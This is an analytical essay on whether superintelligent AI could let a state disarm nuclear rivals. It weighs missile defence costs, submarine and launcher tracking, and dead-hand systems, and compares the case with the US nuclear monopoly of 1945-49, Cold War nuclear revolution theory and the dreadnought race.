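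AI could also make missiles more accurate. In 1983 a secret American study found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. At 99 percent effectiveness, 14 silos would have survived. Greater accuracy would also allow smaller warheads, which Pimpale says could reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands. He thinks this would weaken the moral taboo against a nuclear attack. Smaller warheads would not make the attack safer for the attacker, because the government under attack would have no reason to limit its retaliation.

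An attacker could also try to stop the launch order from reaching the weapons. Lalwani says the American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and mobile command centres. Some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit, so finding them more easily would achieve little.

Winter-Levy is least certain about cyberattacks. Disabling a nuclear network for an hour could give the attacker that hour to find the surviving weapons, though it would not destroy any. Nuclear powers can make this harder by running several networks on different software and defending them with AI. An attacker also cannot properly test its malware on the real network, because the enemy might notice and think a nuclear attack had begun. These are good reasons to doubt a cyberattack would work, but outsiders know too little about nuclear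 networks to rule it out.

Some countries have prepared to retaliate even if their leaders are dead. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister can tell the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation after an attack on its leadership, and Russia has reportedly kept it. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch nuclear weapons automatically if an attack endangered its command system. Goldstein and Salib suggest that more countries might build "dead hand" systems, perhaps ones that fire unless someone regularly cancels the launch.

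Such systems make killing the leadership much less useful, but they also create a risk of accidental war. A system with a 1-in-200 chance each year of launching by mistake would have an almost 10 percent chance of doing so within 20 years.

### Shooting down the missiles that survive

The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) lists 44 American ground-based interceptors. Pimpale gives each interceptor a 55 percent chance of success. If their failures were independent, four fired at one warhead would stop it about 96 percent of the time. At four per warhead, all 44 could engage 11 warheads, with a 63 percent chance of stopping them all. Decoys would reduce those odds.

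AI could help tell warheads from decoys, predict a missile's path and design cheaper interceptors. But Winter-Levy points out that the AI would need reliable data about enemy decoys, and rivals could hide that data or corrupt it by staging misleading missile tests.

Interceptors in orbit could avoid much of the decoy problem by hitting a missile while its engines were still burning. But they would be circling the Earth, so most of them would be out of range of any given launch. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* says the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18.

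That number comes from the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), but one of the study's diagrams shows 1,600 interceptors for a different case. With that many, at least one could reach each of four Hwasong-15 missiles launched in quick succession, provided that the system fired almost automatically. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* adds that this assumes attacks on the middle and southern United States, which are easier to intercept.

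The single-missile version also has a basis in the study. *Strategic Missile Defence*, from VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna, reports on a presentation by James Wells, a co-chair of the study. It gives the number of interceptors needed as more than 1,600 to defend against one solid-fuelled North Korean missile and more than 16,000 to defend against ten launched together. The two claims are roughly consistent, because the study estimates that defending against one solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 would cost about four times as much as defending against one liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15.

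Solid-fuelled missiles are harder to stop because they usually burn out sooner. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculate an interceptor's reach by multiplying its speed by the time available. Suppose it travels at 4 kilometres a second and the defender needs 30 seconds to detect a launch and respond. Against a missile that burns for 190 seconds, which is their estimate for the missiles in China's new silos, the interceptor has 160 seconds and can travel 640 kilometres. Against one that burns for 100 seconds, it has 70 seconds and can travel 280 kilometres. With that shorter range it covers about a fifth of the area, so the defender needs roughly five times as many interceptors.

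AI might shorten the response from 30 seconds to 15. In the 100-second case, the interceptor would then reach 340 kilometres and cover almost 50% more area. The shorter response would also leave no time for a person to decide, and the system might attack a peaceful space launch. A rival could more than cancel the gain by building faster-burning missiles.

### What the cost-exchange ratio can settle

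The American Physical Society study estimates that 5,500 space-based interceptors, enough to counter ten Hwasong-15 missiles, could cost as much as $180 billion, or $18 billion per missile. Another missile would cost North Korea about $20 million. At that price, the defender would have to spend about 900 times as much as North Korea, a cost-exchange ratio the study rounds to 1,000.

According to the study, cheaper rockets could cut the shield's cost by a factor of ten or more. If AI then cut it by another factor of ten, as Pimpale predicts for military hardware in general, the cost ratio would still be about nine to one against the shield.

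Stein and colleagues use a much lower price of $1.3 million per interceptor, which they consider unrealistically low. They calculate that the United States would need more than 5,000 interceptors to stop four North Korean missiles that burn for 100 seconds. North Korea probably can't yet build missiles that burn out this quickly. The interceptors would cost about $1.6 billion for each missile before launch costs, or 80 times the price of the missile. If AI cut that cost tenfold, they would still cost eight times as much as the missile.

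A superpower might be able to afford a missile shield even if the shield costs more than the weapons needed to defeat it. Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. Stein and colleagues report that the navy's SM-3 Block IIA interceptor costs nearly $30 million. At that price, 100,000 would cost about $3 trillion, but if AI made them ten times cheaper, they would cost $300 billion. Satellites in such low orbits last about five years, so replacements would cost another $60 billion a year, plus launches. A superpower could pay that. A rival of similar wealth could defeat the shield for less, but a much poorer rival might not be able to.

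The rival would have options besides building more missiles. A 1990 study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that small weapons fired from the ground could destroy undefended space interceptors at a fortieth of the interceptors' cost. A country could also launch cheap, unarmed rockets to use up the interceptors overhead, then fire its real missiles through the gap. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would avoid a missile shield. Pimpale's calculation could still hold if AI also made all of these countermeasures easy to defeat, but the attacker would then need several large programmes to succeed at once.

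### Weakening a rival without provoking it

Nuclear weapons do not prevent every kind of attack. Goldstein and Salib expect a country with AGI to win more *proxy wars*, in which great powers support opposing sides without fighting each other directly. The United States would not plausibly start a nuclear war over the South China Sea, for example. If China won the race to AGI, American nuclear weapons could protect American territory but not American influence in Asia.

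*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a more ambitious strategy, in which a leading state would build overwhelming conventional forces, persuade its rival's elite that resistance was hopeless, and secretly damage the rival's factories and weapons research. AI would help the leading state judge how far it could go. The rival could respond by using its own AI to detect false claims and sabotage, or by making a credible threat over a smaller demand.

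In Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine used drones to destroy Russian strategic bombers. The recent attack suggests that nuclear threats can fail to protect even part of a nuclear force. Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* points out that Moscow had long said such an attack could provoke a nuclear response. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, and the attack left Russia's submarines and missiles in place. If the United States had carried out the same attack, Moscow might have seen it as the start of a disarming strike.

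The risk also accumulates with each demand. If each of 20 demands had a 2 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, the chance that at least one would is 33 percent. Later demands would probably be more dangerous, since they would come closer to interests the rival would fight for. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, yet have little success making it do things it strongly opposes.

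This strategy could still greatly reduce a nuclear power's influence. It is less certain to remove the threat of retaliation, unless the rival becomes too poor or divided to maintain its weapons.

### How much time the rival would have

A rival has more time to adapt if it notices the danger early. Winter-Levy points out that a country could secretly use AI to find launchers in intelligence it has already collected, so its rival might not know that the launchers were no longer hidden. But a country could hardly hide 100,000 interceptors. This is a serious problem for Pimpale's plan, because he says the interceptors make it viable, and they are also one of the easiest parts to notice.

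He suggests that a state could disguise orbital nuclear weapons as a data centre in space. This would work only if the rival believed the story throughout construction and its spies failed to discover the truth. He estimates that breaking out would take two to five years once a state had a large enough lead in AI.

Pimpale also estimates that the United States currently leads China in AI by about seven months. If that lead stayed the same, China would have equally good AI for most of those two to five years, and could use it to build cheaper missiles and decoys. A disarming attack on China would therefore require the lead to grow substantially. Pimpale thinks it might, because better AI speeds up research on still better AI.

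The American Physical Society study expects American missile defences to remain weak for about 15 years, even against North Korea, but it does not consider what superintelligence might invent. If AI compressed decades of weapons research into a few years, that forecast would be much less useful. Factories, launches and training would still take time, and the rival would only have to preserve enough doubt about the attack's success to make it too risky, which would not require a perfect defence.

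### China, Russia and the smaller nuclear powers

China has about 600 nuclear warheads, far fewer than the United States or Russia, but its own AI industry gives it a good chance of keeping up with new methods of attack. It also has mobile launchers, submarines and 320 silos in three large fields. Stein and colleagues calculate that a shield against the silo fields would need several thousand space-based interceptors under the most optimistic assumptions, and tens of thousands under less optimistic ones. Those numbers would allow only one interceptor per missile. On present evidence, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is probably right that an American attempt to defeat China's deterrent would fail, unless the American lead grows from months to years and China fails to notice what that lead means.

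Russia has the opposite problem, with a large and varied arsenal but no significant AI industry. Pimpale expects its armed forces to rely on freely available models several years behind the best. Russia may have access to better models if Chinese companies such as Xiaomi keep letting anyone download theirs.

Russia's arsenal also shows why a low price for missile defence can be misleading. Stein and colleagues calculate that the United States could build a space-based defence against one field of Russia's large new Sarmat missiles for about $4 billion, assuming their low price for interceptors. But that defence could hit each missile as late as 100 seconds after its engines stopped, when it would already have released most of its warheads. Russia's existing weapons would probably protect it from a disarming attack for some years. After that, its safety would depend on whether simple countermeasures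 still worked against much better AI.

The smaller nuclear powers are more vulnerable, in different ways. Britain relies entirely on submarines, and most countries keep only a fraction of their submarines at sea at any time, so an attacker might have to find very few. But China would have to consider how the United States would respond to an attack on Britain. India, Pakistan and Israel have much smaller forces than the three largest nuclear powers and, according to Pimpale, also lack strong AI industries.

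Defense against North Korea is the clearest case in which a wealthy country could overcome a bad cost-exchange ratio. At the low price that Stein and colleagues use, 5,000 interceptors would cost $6.5 billion, excluding launch costs. But North Korea would keep expanding its arsenal. Militarnyi's *North Korea’s Nuclear Arsenal Is Gradually Outpacing US Missile Defense Capabilities* quotes South Korea's president as saying that the North can produce enough material for up to 20 warheads a year.

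A shield against North Korea would also threaten some Chinese missiles, according to the American Physical Society study, so China might respond even if North Korea could not. The shield would also protect the United States better than its allies, because North Korea could still threaten South Korea and Japan with shorter-range missiles, which spend less time within reach of interceptors in orbit.

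## What nuclear weapons changed after 1945, and what they did not

AI might one day remove countries' ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack, but that ability is fairly new. From July 1945 to August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, so no country could have retaliated in kind. Sole possession of a superior weapon did not bring the United States dominance in those four years. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, blockaded Berlin and built its own bomb. By the mid-1960s each side could destroy the other, yet American planners kept looking for ways to win a nuclear war.

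People who expect superintelligence to change everything and those who expect it to change little both cite this history. We can judge their claims better if we know why the United States gained so little from its nuclear monopoly and how much the later stalemate changed.

### A monopoly with few bombs

The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked. The Department of Energy (1993) released official figures for the early stockpile. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher estimates for every year, and anyone who relies on them will overstate American strength.

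| Year | Bombs, official figure | Combined yield in megatons | Bombs, Gartner's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

A megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT. The first large hydrogen device, which the United States tested in 1952, yielded 10 megatons, more than twice the total yield of the 1949 stockpile.

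In 1949, few Americans knew how many atomic bombs their country had. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a speech from that year by Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the bomb under civilian control. He complained that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred.

Using the early American atomic bombs would have been slow. According to Avey, in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them until mid-1948, and they had to fly from bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. An assembly crew of 39 needed nearly two days to put together one bomb. All the crews together could prepare two a day, so the 50 bombs of 1948 would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took command of the American bomber force late that year, he ordered a practice attack,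 and no bomber crew hit its target. Half of the 303 practice runs missed by more than three kilometres, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to be effective.

The Soviet army had about 175 divisions. A policy paper that President Truman approved in November 1948 estimated that this army could overrun continental Europe and the Near East as far as Cairo in about six months. American planners expected to retreat to Britain and the Mediterranean, bomb Soviet industry, and then raise an army to fight their way back. Holloway reports in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff studied the planned bombing campaign and concluded in May 1949 that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the country. The fragmentary evidence suggests that Soviet planners expected much the same war. Although the Soviet Union could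 not have bombed Chicago, its army's ability to take Paris gave it a form of retaliation before it had a nuclear one.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan to end the US monopoly on atomic weapons. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic operation, from uranium mines to reactors. Its inspectors could enter any country, and no state could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator from punishment. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

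The two governments disagreed about which of them should make concessions first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require their owners to destroy them within three months, with no comparable inspections. The United States would have lost its bombs while Soviet scientists could have kept working in secret. At the end of 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and the talks ended without an agreement.

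A better timetable might not have helped. In a book summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that Stalin was sure the Americans meant to use the bomb against his country, and that he would do anything to get his own. Truman was at first willing to consider cooperation, but found that pursuing it would ruin him politically, especially after the public learned about Soviet atomic spies.

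A government that led in AI and offered to share control once inspections were working would face Gromyko's objection again. Its promise would also be harder to prove. Inspectors can watch engineers take a bomb apart, but they could not be sure that a government had deleted every copy of an AI model.

### Stalin's caution and stubbornness

Stalin said publicly in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. In private, he told his scientists that Hiroshima had broken the balance and that a Soviet bomb would remove "the great danger". He had ordered a crash programme two weeks after the attack.

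Holloway thinks the American nuclear monopoly made Soviet leaders more careful about using force, because a war might turn nuclear, but less willing to compromise, because they feared concessions would invite more pressure. They gave up their request for an occupation zone in Japan when Truman refused, withdrew their troops from Iran in 1946, and dropped their demands on Turkey. But they became more stubborn in negotiations over the postwar settlement, where the Americans had hoped the bomb would make the Soviets more flexible.

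The American monopoly on atomic weapons did not deter the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin in 1948 and 1949. The United States, Britain and France were preparing to create a West German state, which Stalin considered a serious threat. In June 1948, Soviet forces cut the roads, railways and waterways to the Western-held part of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone. They did not yield when Truman sent 60 B-29 bombers to Britain, but none of those aircraft could carry an atomic bomb, and Soviet leaders probably knew it.

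During the Berlin blockade, the Soviets did much less than they could have done. They let Western aircraft supply the city, did not jam their radars, and kept working with Western officials in the centre that managed the flights. They allowed a good deal of trade between their zone and West Berlin. They made no preparations for a wider war, and in May 1949 they lifted the blockade without stopping the creation of West Germany.

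Avey argues that fear of the American bomb helps explain this restraint. He admits there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders discussed a nuclear response when deciding what to do about Berlin, so he relies on their behavior and on what they said about the bomb at other times. Soviet leaders also had other reasons for caution, including the damage from the last war and an American economy almost three times the size of theirs. The monopoly probably helped keep the crisis from becoming a war, but it did not give Truman anything close to control over Soviet policy, even on an issue where his conventional forces in Europe were weak and he most needed the bomb.

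### Proposals for preventive war

Some people thought the United States should use its nuclear monopoly before it ended. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, privately told the American ambassador in London that the Soviets should leave Berlin and eastern Germany or see their cities razed.

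The idea also had supporters in the armed forces. The historian Gentile writes that it became widespread among American planners, who were often cryptic about it because attacking first went against a powerful national ideal. Two officials spoke openly in 1950, when the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb but had very few. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews called for a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned his speech. The air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week.

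According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, preventive war was never seriously considered, probably above all because Americans had a strong moral aversion to starting wars. The diplomat George Kennan also persuaded many officials that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler and could therefore perhaps be contained. Moral aversion is a plausible explanation for the reluctance to start a war, but the government was still prepared to bomb cities once a war had begun. It had already burned Japanese cities, two of them with atomic bombs. In September 1948 Truman approved a policy that the country must be ready to use atomic weapons in a war, and he told his defence secretary that he would order their use if he had to.

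NSC 68, the government's strategy review completed in April 1950, rejected a surprise attack on practical grounds as well. It predicted that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant, that the attack would not make the Soviet leaders surrender, and that the Soviet army could still occupy most of Europe and Asia.

The planners also thought they had more time. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable, though 20 months later than Stalin's government had planned. Soviet scientists copied the design of the Nagasaki bomb, which spies at the American laboratory at Los Alamos had supplied. A government that waits because it expects its lead to last can lose that lead before it acts.

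### Which restraints would return with superintelligence

A shortage of bombs, reluctance to start a war and doubt about the result were all reasons to wait. The Korean War helps to separate these reasons, because the shortage eased while the other restraints remained. The United States had 299 bombs when the war began in 1950 and 841 by 1952, and China, which sent a large army against American troops, had none. Truman still did not use the bomb. Officials who studied its use found few good targets in Korea and feared that bombing China would widen the war. America's NATO allies strongly opposed using it, and a second use against Asians might have ruined the American position in Asia.

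Of these restraints, shortage applies least to AI. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas engineers had to build each bomb by hand. But the first weapons that a superintelligence designed might be as scarce, untested and hard to deliver as the bombs of 1947, and a leader who boasted about them might be bluffing, as Truman was with the B-29s.

Doubt about the result of an attack should be stronger than it was in 1949. The Soviet Union could then only threaten to occupy its neighbours, while China and Russia can now destroy American cities. An attacker relying on AI would also have to trust an untested plan, whereas American bomber crews had learned from practice how poor their aim was.

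Moral restraint would depend on who was ahead and what an attack involved. In 1949 a preventive war would have meant killing millions of people in Soviet cities. If AI seemed to offer a way to disable a rival's weapons while killing few people, the American public might accept it. Another government might never have shared America's reluctance. Pimpale's definition of a decisive advantage requires the leader to be willing to stop everyone else from catching up. The United States was not willing to do that in 1949, so by this definition it had no decisive advantage, regardless of what its bombers could have done.

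The greatest difference is that atomic bombs could not help anyone build better ones. In 49 months the Americans went from two weapons to 170, but their lead did nothing to slow Soviet scientists. An AI that improved its successors could make a lead grow. Without such self-improvement, an AI monopoly might be much shorter than the nuclear one. Ferguson, who compares the two monopolies, reports Anthropic's estimate that others would match its Mythos model within six to 18 months. He calls American self-restraint a striking feature of the late 1940s, and China's leaders would need great faith in that restraint to feel safe today.

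### The theory of the nuclear revolution

Some strategists saw early on that the American nuclear monopoly would matter less than what followed it. In February 1946 the Yale Institute of International Studies circulated a restricted draft, *Atomic Power and World Order* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), which was published later that year as *The Absolute Weapon*. In the book, Bernard Brodie argued that having more bombs than an enemy would not guarantee superiority. If 2,000 bombs are enough to destroy a country's economy, a state with 6,000 has little advantage over one with 2,000. He concluded that the most important task for the United States was to make sure it could retaliate after an attack.

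Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, developed this into a theory of international politics in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). He starts from a point Fearon also makes, that a defeated country can still destroy the victor. *The revolution that failed* (Green 2020) quotes his summary: "No one can win an all-out nuclear war." Jervis therefore expected that the superpowers would not fight each other and that crises between them would be rare. Each would find it easy to defend what it had and hard to take anything from the other, and the side with more weapons would not get its way more often.

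The theory also implies less competition, not only for warheads but also for allies and distant bases. This is the prediction that critics attack.

### Why the superpowers kept competing

The American stockpile grew from 841 weapons in 1952 to 18,638 in 1960. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, it peaked at 31,255 in 1967, more than 15 times the number in Brodie's example. The buildup of the 1950s could have been a race to secure the ability to retaliate, which would fit the theory, but the United States kept seeking superiority after both sides had that ability.

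Lieber and Press argue in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* that this was a reasonable response to a stalemate that was less secure than the theory assumed. According to an Air University review, they think stalemate is hard to achieve and may not last. They also think it leaves states with the problem of deterring conventional attacks, which had undermined massive retaliation.

*The myth of the nuclear revolution* (Craig and Amadae, 2021) summarises an account that dates an assured Soviet ability to retaliate to 1962 and mutual assured destruction to 1965. On these dates, the Soviet Union needed about 13 years from its first test to acquire a reliable deterrent. Until then, it depended partly on American leaders' fear that a few Soviet weapons would survive an American attack.

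Brendan Green looks mainly at the later Cold War, when the United States again sought nuclear superiority even though both sides had thousands of warheads. In a 2017 article, he and Austin Long argued that Soviet officials took the American effort seriously and worried that they might not be able to keep a secure deterrent indefinitely. If both governments doubted that the nuclear stalemate would last, they had reason to keep competing.

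### Tracking submarines and mobile missiles

Long and Green's *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) is the most direct challenge to the idea that hidden weapons are safe. It describes how the United States learned to find the Soviet submarines and mobile missiles that were supposed to survive an attack. The American navy laid listening devices on the seabed and cabled them to stations on shore. Ships towed lines of microphones, and other stations intercepted the submarines' radio signals. American submarines could then follow Soviet ones at close range. In 1969 the USS *Lapon* followed a Soviet missile submarine for 47 days without the Soviet crew noticing.

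To find missiles on land and learn how their launchers moved, American agencies used satellites to intercept radio signals and later added drones. Long and Green conclude that these efforts were far more successful than most experts believed, so hidden forces were also more vulnerable.

Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises Long and Green's research but predicts that defenders of the older view will object to how often they write "likely", "could have" and "strong suggestions". Such caution is unavoidable when the records are secret, but evidence that submarines could be followed does not establish that all of them could be destroyed at once, before any could fire. Long and Green also warn readers not to confuse their argument with stronger claims. Mobile launchers can be hard to hit too. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew many missions against Iraq's, but analysts could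 not afterwards confirm that they had destroyed any.

The Soviet Union adapted once it understood the danger. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who began selling secrets in the late 1960s, is generally thought to have revealed how easily the Americans were tracking Soviet submarines. The Soviet navy built quieter boats and kept many of its missile submarines in protected waters near home. A counterforce advantage could therefore last for years and still depend on the other side not knowing about it.

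Even a large advantage might not have been enough to prevent devastating retaliation. Leitenberg, in *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, judges that each superpower had long been able to destroy the other's industry after any plausible losses. Long and Green show that an attack would have destroyed more of the other side's forces than people thought, but not that too little would have survived to retaliate on that scale.

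### Planners and presidents

Defenders of the theory have two main replies. The first is that governments competed because they misunderstood their situation. Jervis thought American planners treated nuclear weapons like ordinary ones, for which numbers and accuracy decide who wins. Craig and Amadae add that a long-standing policy can still be irrational. The United States refused to recognise communist China for thirty years and fought for South Vietnam for a decade, and most historians now regard both policies as mistakes. The second reply is that an arms programme can outlive its strategic purpose if it brings jobs, money and influence to powerful people.

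The reply has some merit, but if restraint confirms the theory and competition is merely a mistake, nothing a state does could count against the theory. Craig and Amadae accuse Lieber and Press of similarly circular reasoning, for treating long-standing policies as rational because they lasted. Counting warheads cannot settle the dispute for either side.

The better reply is Craig and Amadae's distinction between military planners, who prepared to win a nuclear war throughout the Cold War, and political leaders, who avoided one whenever a crisis made it seem possible. In September 1961, during another crisis over Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen outlined a surprise attack on 88 targets meant to destroy the small Soviet long-range force. He thought it had a fair chance of substantial success. But a few surviving weapons could have killed millions of Americans, and President Kennedy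 did not attack.

A year later, during the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. Kennedy still promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, which is good evidence that superiority did not make him willing to fight. The crisis does little to show that superiority was worthless, however, because Nikita Khrushchev arguably gave up more when he removed his missiles from Cuba under pressure from a stronger opponent.

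Before either side had a fully secure deterrent, leaders had also begun to say that nuclear war was unacceptable. In 1954, after the hydrogen bomb tests, the Soviet premier Georgy Malenkov warned that a new world war would mean the end of civilisation. President Eisenhower made a similar point to Soviet leaders in Geneva the next year. Holloway argues that by the mid-1950s each nuclear power's leaders understood this and knew that the others did too. These leaders still oversaw an enormous arms build-up.

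Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, argues that Green attacks a straw man. The Cold War contradicts the theory if the theory predicts that nuclear powers will stop competing, but is consistent with it if the prediction is that they will compete without fighting a major war. Even so, one rivalry that lasted four decades is a small sample, and luck may have helped prevent a war.

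### Aims, methods and limits after 1945

Nuclear weapons changed military methods more than any invention before them. Governments came to rely on threats to retaliate, and on missiles and submarines that they hoped never to use in battle. Nuclear weapons changed aims much less. American planners still wanted superiority, as the offset strategies and the missile shield show, and the American and Soviet governments both still wanted allies and influence abroad. Political leaders did come to put avoiding a major war ahead of winning one, but only after the limits on what war could achieve had changed, because the Soviet bomb and the hydrogen bomb had made victory look worthless.

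Nuclear weapons most changed the limits on what great powers could attempt. By the mid-1960s neither superpower could try to conquer the other without risking its own cities. The years after the Soviet collapse provide a second test, because the United States then had a larger lead over every other country than any state in modern history. Craig and Amadae argue that it could not use this lead to dominate Russia or China because both could still retaliate. The test is imperfect because American leaders may not have wanted to dominate them, but the smaller deterrents survived a much greater imbalance than existed in 1949.

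People who think superintelligence would continue the old pattern can therefore point to several facts. When the United States was the only state with nuclear weapons, it could not make the Soviet Union give way in Germany. The Soviet Union built its own bomb sooner than expected. American presidents with a large nuclear advantage stayed cautious, even when an adviser told them that an attack might work.

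People who expect a break can use the same history. Two new weapons took about twenty years to create the limits that Fearon relies on, so another technology might remove them in less. Some of the reasons the monopoly failed, such as slow assembly and inaccurate bombers, were problems that American engineers soon solved. The search for a way to disarm the other side never stopped, and it went further than outsiders knew.

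Nuclear weapons broke the old order by making conquest harder, whereas a superintelligence that brought dominance would have to make it easier. Its owner would also begin in a worse position than Truman, who faced no nuclear-armed rival. The nuclear precedent is therefore stronger evidence against quick dominance than against lasting change, unless AI can improve itself in a way that bombs could not. If it can, the comparison is weakest on recovery time, because a rival might not get as long as the Soviet Union, which took four years to build a bomb and 13 to be sure of using it.

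## What other military technologies suggest, from battleships to drones

Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, since a single one can destroy a city. Most new weapons have changed warfare less, and states have gained and lost leads in them many times. In 1906 Britain completed a battleship that outclassed every other afloat, and Germany had a comparable one in service within three years. In 1898 an army with machine guns killed about 11,000 Sudanese in a few hours and lost 48 men. A lead in superintelligence might be matched within a few years, as Britain's was, or it might allow a victory as one-sided as the one in Sudan.

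Four questions help to compare such cases: how large was the lead, how long did it last, what did the leading state gain from it, and did the limits on force change?

### Why an invention is rarely enough

Strategists speak of a *revolution in military affairs* when new technology helps to greatly change how armies fight. The American defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich set out the idea in *Cavalry to Computer*, a 1994 article in The National Interest. He lists four elements of such a revolution: a new technology, weapons that use it, new ways of fighting with those weapons, and forces reorganised to suit them. Armies that combine all four often become at least ten times as effective. Krepinevich finds as many as ten such revolutions since the fourteenth century.

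Cannon took about a hundred years to transform siege warfare. European armies had them in significant numbers by the late 1320s, but besieged towns still surrendered mostly because they ran out of supplies. Gunmakers then lengthened the barrels, cheaper iron cut the price of a gun by about a third, and better powder made each shot more powerful. In the 1420s, many more towns finally began to surrender because artillery had ruined their defences.

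Rivals often have the same equipment and use it differently. For example, the American and Japanese navies both had modern aircraft carriers before the Second World War, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, credits the American advantage to better ideas about how to use them. That explanation is debatable. Japan sent six carriers together against Pearl Harbor before the United States had tried anything similar, and American shipyards later built far more carriers than Japan could.

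The historians Knox and Murray (2001), in *The Dynamics of Military Revolution, 1300-2050*, distinguish revolutions in military affairs from larger *military revolutions*. Armed forces direct revolutions in military affairs themselves, usually with great difficulty. Military revolutions come from vast social and political change, and governments have much less control over them. Modern War Institute's *On the Precipice of a New Era of Warfare* lists the five that Knox and Murray identify: the rise of the modern state in the seventeenth century, the French Revolution, the Industrial Revolution, the First World War and nuclear weapons.

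If superintelligence only helped armies choose targets and plan supplies, it would be a revolution in military affairs. The Strategy Bridge's *Why RMAs Still Matter* quotes Knox and Murray's warning that such revolutions are no "substitute for strategy". If superintelligence also ran laboratories, factories and ministries, the closer comparison would be the Industrial Revolution, and rivals would find such an economy much harder to copy than a weapon.

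### Stephen Biddle on how armies use their weapons

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, is more sceptical about new technology than Krepinevich. According to Columbia's Saltzman Institute, he believes differences in how armies use technology often matter more than changes in the technology itself. He thinks the most important adaptations are often dispersal and concealment, which Weisiger also describes.

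Biddle applied this argument to Ukraine in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, August 2023). The heavy tank losses there, which many people took as proof that the tank was finished, had precedents in both world wars. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half their original tanks in a year and a half. In 1943 Germany lost 113 percent of its January tank stock, which was possible only because its factories kept building more. In 1918 Britain lost 98 percent of its tanks in four days at the Battle of Amiens, and few people concluded that tanks were obsolete.

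Biddle also estimated that artillery caused about two casualties per hundred shells in the First World War, three in the Second and eight in Ukraine, where drones helped gunners find their targets. He considers this a steady improvement over a century.

His figures are out of date. The estimate for Ukraine assumes that artillery caused 85 percent of Russian casualties, but drones now cause most of them. Tank losses are a poor guide too, because an army that stops sending tanks into assaults will lose fewer of them. Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) reports that, according to a Ukrainian military spokesman in September 2026, Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults.

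The general argument has held up better, since both armies adapted and neither has won. But it is less reassuring about superintelligence than about earlier inventions. If skill matters more than equipment, a machine that could teach an army to fight well would be supplying the more important one. Soldiers would still need time to train, and officers would have to accept its advice.

### HMS Dreadnought and the German reply

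Britain began building HMS *Dreadnought* in October 1905 and had her in service by December 1906. She carried ten 12-inch guns when most battleships had four, and her steam turbines made her about three knots faster. Congress had already authorised two American battleships with only heavy main guns, and Japan had started work on a similar ship, but Britain finished first because its shipyards were faster.

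Krepinevich writes that Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who directed Germany's naval expansion, viewed the period from 1906 to 1910 with alarm. Germany's first dreadnought, *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909. By then Britain had seven, counting battlecruisers, which had similar guns but thinner armour. When war began in August 1914, Britain had 29 such ships and Germany had 17.

Krepinevich calls the advantage from *Dreadnought* "ephemeral". Britain stayed ahead at sea because it could pay for more ships, including eight that it ordered under its 1909 programme alone. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the Royal Navy lost more ships and men than the Germans did, but it still had the larger fleet and kept blockading Germany.

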